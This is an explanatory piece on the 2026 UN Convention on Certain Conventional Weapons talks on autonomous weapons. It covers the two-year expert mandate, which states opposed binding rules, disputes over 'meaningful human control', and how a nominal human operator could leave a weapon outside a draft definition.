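The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding one immediately.

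About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Governments also disagree about wording. The Cove notes that 42 states asked for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, whereas NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

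The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, without settling its legal status. A 2025 working draft defined autonomous weapons as those that identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks, and it called for human judgement and control suited to the context. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) gives a similar definition and adds that a remotely operated drone may fall outside it, because a person decides on the targets. It also says that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit. A crew that launches a cruise missile at coordinates from a false record also doesn't know what the missile will hit, although in that case a person chose the target.

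An instrument built on this definition would not cover a weapon that a person aims and fires on poor data. Only the existing law of war would cover it, mainly through the duty to verify targets. The new rules could apply to an air-defence battery in automatic mode but not to the same battery when an operator approves each shot, even if the operator has six seconds and sees only the computer's label. A government might avoid the rules by adding such an operator, unless the experts also specify what the person approving a shot has to know.
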